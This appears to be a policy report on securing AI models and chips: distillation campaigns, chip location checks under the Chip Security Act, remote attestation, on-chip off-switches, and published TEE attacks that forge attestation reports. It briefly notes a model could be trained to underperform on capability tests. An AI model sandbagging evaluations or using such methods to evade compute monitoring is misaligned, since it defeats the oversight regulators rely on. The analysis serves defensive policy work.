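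All the remaining duties fall on people who had no part in the theft, and some of those duties may now do harm. For example, a hospital network in a friendly country might wait months for a license to use the model to find flaws in its own systems, while the agency that stole the model is already using it to attack them. Officials could speed up the license if they knew about the theft, but in this example they don't.

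Export law might still limit where a thief can run stolen model weights. If it covers the weights, companies within reach of US law risk penalties for hosting the copy or passing it on. This would hinder a criminal group that has to rent computers, though it would matter little to a state with its own data centers.

### Losing secrecy without a theft

A competitor can acquire many of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in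 millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies say the companies used intermediaries to get around regional bans, bought subscriptions in bulk and spread their requests across many providers so that no single one would see the whole campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three of the same companies, working through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach, so the fraudulent accounts may be hard to spot. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, and it linked the largest operation to Alibaba, according to the radio station WDEZ. At the end of that month OpenAI also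 accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer questions about the advisory from the Associated Press (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice among AI companies worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had already claimed in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

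Both governments' accounts have problems. The US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They may have merged several campaigns into one, which would not undermine the main accusation. The ministry denied the accusation but also defended distillation. In July, before the agencies published their more detailed account, independent researchers questioned an earlier American claim about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 for lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

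Protections against weight theft do little against distillation. A billion tokens of text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, about 1/250 of a one-terabyte file of weights, and a distiller gets them through the channel the developer built for customers. Checking that each answer came from the model doesn't help, because a distiller wants real answers. The agencies recommended watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. If a developer suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

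The distiller gets a different, possibly weaker model and has to pay to train it, but the conditions a regulator attached to the original do not carry over to it.

Research ideas can leak too, and they are even harder to contain than a model's answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) examines how to protect new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such ideas exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors. The experts consulted for it rated human routes, including careless talk by employees, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest.

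Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five *insight security levels*, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, programs against insider threats and divided networks, which the researchers think a company could probably manage without changing what kind of organization it is. The fourth and fifth may require isolated buildings shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. From the second level up, the main measure is compartmentalization, so that fewer people know the whole of an idea and fewer machines store it. All of this is in addition to suitable protection for the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The researchers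 do not recommend a level for any company, but they expect the strictest ones to hamper research more than equivalent protection for weights would, since a company can lock up a file without restricting whom its scientists talk to.

Better ideas also weaken any rule with a fixed compute threshold. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continues, matching a model that took *C* operations will take, *t* months later,

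*C* × 2^(−*t*/8) operations.

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be at the threshold of the 2025 export rule. Eight months later, a developer with up-to-date methods could match it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would fall to the threshold in about 27 months. Leaked insights would let a competitor with outdated methods catch up with this trend sooner.

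### How long secrecy must last

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared it to a model that Anthropic had on general release only the month before. Moonshot itself acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Still, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months rather than years. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them.

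Keeping a model's weights secret limits who has a dangerous ability only until an open model has the same ability, even if nobody steals anything. Suppose the open model appears eight months after the closed one. A thief who takes the closed model in the first week gets the ability nearly eight months early, while one who needs seven months gets it only one month early. After the eighth month, a rule that keeps the closed model from certain people no longer keeps the ability from them.

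How much time better security could add to those eight months depends on how the followers keep up. If distillation is the core of their strategy, as the US agencies believe, closing off access would lengthen the gap, and secrecy is worth more than it appears from the present gap. If they mostly rely on their own research, the gap would stay about the same however well American developers guarded their models. Fast distillation would also produce the short interval between American and Chinese releases that the Chinese ministry cites as evidence of independent ability. A better test would be how far followers fall behind when a developer keeps a model from the public for several months, because distillers need the model's answers to learn from. Withholding a model therefore delays them even where it doesn't stop a spy.

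Secrecy can be valuable even if it is sure to fail eventually, because people can use the delay to reduce the danger. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, and vetted defenders with early access repair 50 a week. An eight-month lead gives them more than the 20 weeks they need, but with a one-month lead they repair only about 200 flaws before attackers get the same ability. After week 20, further secrecy doesn't help with these flaws. The delay is much less useful if the repairs are never installed, or if nobody uses the time to reduce the danger. For example, a six-month delay in access to a dangerous biological design mostly postpones the danger unless someone spends those months on vaccines or on screening DNA orders.

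Secrecy also keeps a model from everyone who cannot afford to steal it. RAND estimates that a top-priority state operation can cost up to $1 billion, while downloading an open model costs almost nothing. Even if three governments steal a model, hundreds of criminal groups may still have to wait for an open equivalent. A staged release meant to keep the model from criminals would then still achieve most of its purpose. The expense of theft does little to protect an export control aimed at a rival state, because the rival is among the few that can pay. The same theft can therefore defeat an export control but leave a staged release largely intact, as long as the thief keeps the copy private. If the thief publishes the copy or loses it to another thief, both fail.

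A stolen model goes out of date, so a thief who wants to keep up must steal the next one as well. That multiplies the effort if each theft requires a new operation. But if the thief still has access to the developer's network, stealing each new model may take only the time needed to copy it.

Finally, defenders relying on a delay need to know roughly how long it will last. If they plan on eight months but a thief takes the model in the first week, they may leave the most dangerous flaws until month six. An undetected theft therefore shortens the delay and leads defenders to use the remaining time badly. A regulator that permits a staged release can reduce this risk by having defenders repair the worst flaws first, on a schedule that assumes an early theft.

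## Verifying where exported AI chips are

The United States no longer has an export rule written for model weights, but it still restricts exports of the chips that train and run models. Chips are easier to control than weights in one respect, because nobody can copy them. If smugglers take a thousand chips from Malaysia to China, an inspector in Malaysia can discover that they are missing.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan 2025) that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has no reliable way to tell where chips end up after the first export. Typically, a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group,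 in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, but the figure could range from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

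The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them. Many of its supporters favor *delay-based location verification*, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message.

### Timing a signed reply

The check uses *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a *challenge*, a new random number each time. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The landmark checks the signature to identify the chip and measures the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply.

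No signal travels faster than light, so this time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel at most *v* kilometers per second, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a reply after 3 milliseconds allows at most

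300,000 × 0.003 / 2 = 450 km.

Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in the glass fiber that carries most internet traffic, so at that speed the same reply could have come from at most 300 km away.

Near a border, the signal speed a regulator assumes can change which country it thinks a chip is in. The Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 km from Hanoi. If a landmark in Hanoi gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, a regulator that assumes the signal traveled through fiber would conclude that the chip is not in Nanning. But radio signals travel at almost the speed of light, so a smuggler with a direct radio link could get an answer from Nanning in about 2.2 milliseconds, plus the time the chip needs to sign. Assuming the higher speed is therefore safer, although it widens the circle where the chip could be.

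Even without tampering, chips usually seem farther away than they are, because cables don't run in straight lines and both network equipment and signing add delays. If a chip takes 1 millisecond to sign, it can appear up to 150 km too far away. The regulator could subtract the usual signing time, but a smuggler who made the chip sign faster could then make it seem closer than it is. It is safer to use several landmarks near the data centers, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle.

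This method is accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small network delay can prevent that accuracy. Satellite positioning (GPS) is more precise in the open, but its signals often cannot get through a data center's walls and are easy to forge.

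Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves an ordinary computer behind to answer challenges in its place. That computer cannot sign a challenge because the key is in the chip, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply. The round trip takes about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, which is too slow if the landmark in Kuala Lumpur requires an answer within 3 milliseconds. The chip cannot sign in advance because nobody can predict the random number in the challenge. Since a relay can only add delay, it can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer.

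A smuggler can still delay a chip's response on purpose. According to Mulligan, this would make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert the regulator. But the smuggler can blame a bad network, or unplug the chip and report it broken. The regulator has to decide how many such excuses to investigate. If 100,000 chips were monitored and 1 percent failed the check each month for innocent reasons, BIS, which is already short of money and staff, would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms a month.

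### Defeating the check for one chip or ten thousand

The timing argument requires that the chip's key exist only inside the chip, that the chip's *firmware* (its built-in software) use the key only as intended, and that the landmark report the true time. A smuggler could try to violate any of these conditions, but how the cost grows with the number of chips depends on which one.

| Attack | For one chip | For ten thousand chips |
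|---|---|---|
| Copying the chip's key | Possible for a well-equipped laboratory | Very expensive if each chip needs its own extraction |
| Altering the firmware | Difficult, because someone must first find a suitable flaw | Little extra work, because the same flaw affects every chip of that model |
| Compromising a landmark | Requires breaking into a server | Little extra work, because the server can lie about every chip it checks |

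If someone copies the chip's key, the computer left behind in Kuala Lumpur can sign the challenges, and the chip passes every check while it is in Shenzhen. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would require highly specialized tools.

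Whether smugglers would bother to extract a chip's key depends on the price of the chip. Mulligan mentions a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If extracting a key cost $5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 13 percent to the price of a chip, which many buyers would probably pay. At $50,000, it would more than double the price. Extracting the keys from ten thousand chips would cost $50 million at the lower figure and $500 million at the higher one.

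Altering a chip's firmware is not enough to defeat the timing check, because a chip in Shenzhen would still respond too late. It helps a smuggler only if it exposes the chip's key or lets a chip still in Malaysia impersonate those that left. Whether either is possible depends on how the chip protects its identity. The manufacturer can fix the flaw and have landmarks reject chips running the old firmware, but this does not recover chips that were smuggled out before the fix.

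An attacker who compromises a landmark doesn't have to tamper with the chips. They can make the landmark report 3-millisecond replies from ten thousand chips that are really in China. A landmark is an ordinary internet server, which attackers understand much better than the inside of a chip. To make this attack harder, the regulator could require fast replies to two landmarks run by different companies. But if both landmarks run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker compromise both.

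For someone with a handful of chips, none of these attacks is likely to be worth the trouble, and unplugging the chips is much easier. A state that wants ten thousand chips would do better to look for a flaw in the firmware or break into the landmarks than to open chips one by one. It might also try to steal the manufacturer's signing key, which could let it vouch for chips that don't exist.

### The Chip Security Act

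Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version a few days later. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, as Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill.

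The bill does not insist on pings. The original, in Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), called for a "chip security mechanism" without listing any methods in its definition. The June 2026 text lists several:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certification that all chips are accounted for, by an American company or another entity that the Commerce Department considers reliable
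- pings from a trusted landmark server.

An American company that certifies its own chips would have to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the act requires only one method, so it could take effect without any chip being pinged.

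Audits need the least computer security. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips but has sold 1,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 chips at random has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). The audit works only if the owner cannot prepare. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move things before the inspectors arrive. In this example, the owner would borrow 1,000 chips from another site. Relabeled chips could fool an inspector who only reads labels, but not one who also checks a signed reply from each chip. Such an inspector could also catch a copied key, because the chip it came from would be missing.

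Certification is cheaper but relies on the owner's honesty. A large American cloud company has a lot to lose from a false statement, so its certification deserves some trust. That deterrent doesn't work on a shell company that plans to disappear, and the bill would not let such a company certify itself unless Commerce judged it reliable.

The deadline for requiring the mechanisms has grown from 180 days after enactment in the May 2025 version to a year in the later versions. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible methods by about July 2027, propose rules by September and put the requirement into force by December. A study of stronger methods would be due within two years of enactment. Commerce would then have up to two more years to require them, if it chose to, so they might not be required until the end of 2030.

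The clause on tampering became weaker between March and June 2026. The committee's version says the final rule must include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, including when there is evidence that someone tried to disable, spoof or otherwise manipulate it. In the June version, the rule "may include" this duty. Without it, a company could notice that someone had interfered with its chips and not tell BIS, and BIS would lose much of the benefit of any tamper-evident mechanism.

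The June text also directs Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at-scale," which would show whether an attack that works on one chip is practical for ten thousand. But the estimate is part of the two-year study, so it could arrive a year after the first mechanisms become mandatory.

The June version does not direct Commerce to require a *kill switch*, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, *geofencing*, which would stop it from working in the wrong place, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. A chip that turns up in China would therefore keep working. Investigators can use the location check to identify which buyer to question and which orders to refuse. Those consequences matter to a data center company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but much less to a shell company that has already closed.

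By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense act, according to Faisal. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on December 3. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear which version of the tampering clause it contained.

### Whether the check is feasible

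Supporters argue that the method is cheap because the chips already have the hardware for it. IAPS estimates that the method would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. By comparison, a *Financial Times* investigation that Transformer cites found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

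A demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a chip then subject to the controls, also succeeded. It used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a full system would need few new buildings or machines. The demonstration is good evidence that a cooperative chip can answer and that a landmark can time the reply, but much weaker evidence that the method would work against an owner who wants to cheat and has months alone with the hardware.

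The chip industry disputed that the method was ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other groups in calling the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review first. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster supports the bill and said that the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. But his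 account fits Nvidia's acknowledgment in 2025 that sending limited data about a chip's location was technically feasible.

Nvidia's later actions also make it hard to call the basic check "infeasible". On November 30, 2026, it said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. The software judges location from data about the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 alone. The company did not say when the requirement would take effect.

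The check still seems to be untested against a determined owner. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an attacker with ample resources could fake an approved location for a chip. Commerce could test this by giving specialists a few hundred chips and a budget, and asking them to make the chips pass the check from the wrong country. If this cost them $100,000 per chip, the check would probably stop most smuggling for profit, but it would stop very little if they found one flaw that worked on every chip, at least until someone repaired it.

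Coverage is another weakness. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that, according to Nvidia, work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the H100 demonstration suggests that older chips could support some form of location check. Smugglers can also buy chips without going through a neocloud.

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a thousand chips in Malaysia, and every one would pass the check. BIS's November rule on remote access addresses this, but enforcing it requires information about customers rather than chip locations.

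### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia made the statement after Chinese authorities asked about the security of its chips. Critics of location checks compare them to the Clipper Chip, which the US government proposed in the 1990s and which would have let officials read encrypted communications.

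Supporters reply that a location check does not need a kill switch or a backdoor. The landmark receives a signature and a time, but no information about the data on the chip. Burga says the check does not even reveal the chip's exact location. Phones have had similar functions for years, and owners can disable a stolen iPhone remotely.

This reply answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, but not the whole objection. The software that answers pings has to accept messages from outside, and a flaw in it could let an attacker into the chip. The added risk is probably small if that software only signs a short number, and larger if it also collects data about the server, as Fleet Intelligence does. The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It also directs Commerce to study whether stronger protections would introduce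 new vulnerabilities.

A ping also needs a network connection, and a well-protected data center may deliberately have very few, like the isolated facility that RAND designed to keep a state from stealing model weights. Opening a connection to a landmark would weaken that isolation, although the messages are tiny and operators could restrict them tightly. Such a site could be audited instead, since the bill lets Commerce vary the method.

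The records from the checks need protection too. The bill would allow Commerce to keep a list of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the list to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. A foreign intelligence agency that copied the list would learn the location and users of much of the advanced computing power outside the United States.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry, because foreign customers who distrust chips that report their location may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even if the mechanism is technically harmless. Under certain conditions, the bill allows Commerce to waive its requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Location checks could also help sales by making officials more willing to approve exports to countries with a higher risk of smuggling.

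The objection would be much stronger against Foster's planned next step. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of that license before the chip can connect. These requirements would make smuggled chips less useful, which a location check alone cannot do. But legitimate chips would also depend on the licensing system, so an attacker who disabled it could keep hospitals, banks and laboratories from using chips they had bought lawfully.

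## Remote attestation and controls built into AI chips

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing. A regulator could investigate that with *remote attestation*, in which a chip sends a distant party a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it runs. Other proposals would also let chips enforce rules, for example by stopping work when a license runs out. All of these measures need hardware that its owner cannot tamper with, even with plenty of time and good tools.

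### Attestation step by step

Attestation already exists in cloud computing, where customers put sensitive data on someone else's machines. Chipmakers offer these customers a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect data and code even from the machine's owner. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's is Confidential Computing. A TEE can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

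Suppose a regulator wants to check that a data center is running an approved model with its safety filters on. Attestation would take six steps, and each one depends on something staying secure.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key into the chip, or a secret number from which the chip calculates its keys. The factory must not leak a copy, and nobody must be able to read the secret out of the finished chip.
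2. The chipmaker signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chipmaker's own signing key is the root of trust, and anyone who steals it can certify fake chips.
3. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip *measures* the software, which means that it calculates a hash of it. The firmware that does this must have no exploitable flaws, and nobody must be able to change the result afterwards.
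4. The regulator sends an unpredictable challenge, as in a location check, so that the owner cannot prepare a report in advance while the approved software is still running.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the challenge. Nothing outside the protected part of the chip must be able to use the key.
6. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values. Nobody must have altered the list, and the machine that answered must be the one doing the work.

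The regulator has little control over most of these conditions. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE, says its users must trust that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and issues authentic certificates.

The measurement in a correct report identifies a program but does not show that it is free of bugs. It covers only the software present at launch, so a regulator who wants to check which model is running would want that software to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. This would help detect a developer who gets one model approved and serves customers another.

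An AI server has to produce two reports, one from its main processor and one from its AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the AI chip releases the keys for a session only after the checks succeed, and the links between the chips are encrypted. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that a customer cannot yet use attestation to confirm which program manages the connections between Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or how the switches between them route data. A regulator who wanted to know how many chips worked together on a training run would need that information.

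The last condition in step 6 is also hard to meet. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection it arrives on. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from passing on a genuine report from one machine while the client sent its data to another. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. A data center could exploit the same weakness by keeping one compliant server to produce reports for the regulator while its other servers did something else.

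### From reporting to enforcement

Attestation only produces evidence, which somebody still has to act on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes hardware that could also act on the evidence. Its design, *flexHEG*, puts an AI chip and all its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

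The guarantee processors in a data center could combine their records into one claim, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. They could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, or by encrypting the weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices could run them. The power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

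Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. They also point out that a developer could train a model to do badly on a capability test, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. They expected US export controls and demand for better model security to drive development. Nvidia has since extended confidential computing to groups of Blackwell chips, as they had hoped, but export policy has been less helpful. The AI Diffusion Rule, which they cited, would have required extensive security at some foreign data centers, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

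An off-switch has a narrower purpose. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny circuits, or *security blocks*, into each AI chip. Each block controls some small but essential function, such as directing data left or right, and performs it only while it has permission. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
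2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, because smugglers could block an "off" signal by keeping the chip offline.

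A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The blocks contain only the authorizer's public key, so there is no secret to extract. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who normally need only one way in, because someone who wants to unlock the chip must now defeat a great many blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, an attacker has to disable all of them, and each attempt has a 99 percent chance of success. The chance of unlocking the chip is then

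0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. A mistake in the design of the block would be present in all 1,000 copies, and one trick might then disable them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

Security blocks would have to be built into new chips, and Petrie's case for them rests on analysis of the design, not on attacks against a finished chip. He had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch, which could arrive sooner because it would use security hardware that chips already have. However, skilled physical attackers might defeat it at a single point. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about on-chip security in general. They think it could eventually give the clearest view of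 what AI chips are doing, but still faces "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges," including suppliers that the parties to an agreement don't trust. They expect that cheaters could get around it until research makes substantial progress.

### When the owner is the attacker

The owner of a chip can open the server, attach instruments and keep trying for months. In 2025, researchers showed that such attacks need not be expensive. The most damaging was TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues made public in October 2025 and describe in a paper of the same name (2026). They obtained the attestation key of an Intel processor that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report they liked, on any processor. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no TEE protection, by presenting another computer's report as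 their own. A data center that did the same could assure a regulator that it was running an approved model while running anything it wanted.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, a forged report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000.

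Two other attacks from 2025 worked on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap also extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware," according to the researchers' summary, quoted in *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM got past the memory protection of both Intel and AMD.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, another attack, which makes an Intel processor sign a false measurement. The signature is genuine and the key never leaves the chip, so a regulator would have no leaked key to revoke. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was also the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

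Other attacks needed no physical access. In April a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud company read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In September *Mior* (2026) achieved the same with a related method. The most recent attack, *SKYFALL*, extracts data from AMD's protected virtual machines but is not described as a way to forge reports.

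An attack from May is particularly awkward for regulators because installing an update does not make a compromised chip's attestation reports trustworthy again. AMD's chips calculate their attestation keys from a secret seed, and each firmware version gets a different key so that old firmware with known flaws cannot pass for new firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Anyone who has a chip's seed can calculate its key for any firmware version.

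All of these attacks assume the attacker controls the server's own software, as its owner does. The table shows what else the researchers needed.

| Attack | Made public | Extra equipment | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 device | Intel (SGX) and AMD, with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
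| Fabricked | April 2026 | None | AMD Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| Seed extraction | May 2026 | None | AMD EPYC Milan |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel (TDX and SGX) and AMD, with current DDR5 memory |
| Mior | September 2026 | None | AMD (SEV-SNP) |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | None | AMD (SEV-SNP) |

The chipmakers treat the two kinds of attack differently. AMD accepted Fabricked as a flaw and released new firmware, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning its TEEs were never supposed to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update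 cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes for another physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

This position is reasonable for the customers that TEEs were designed for. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, who would normally have to get past guards and locked doors to attach a device to a server. But those guards don't protect a regulator who suspects the company that employs them. Attestation on today's chips, though useful when the owner is honest, is therefore weak evidence about an owner who wants to cheat.

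### Enclosures, inspections and fleets

One response is to keep the machines away from anyone with a motive to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking software without revealing it, recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider with tightly controlled buildings, run the TEE. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation shows what code is running but not where, and proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a secure data center. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also relies on an organization to guard the machines and endorse them.

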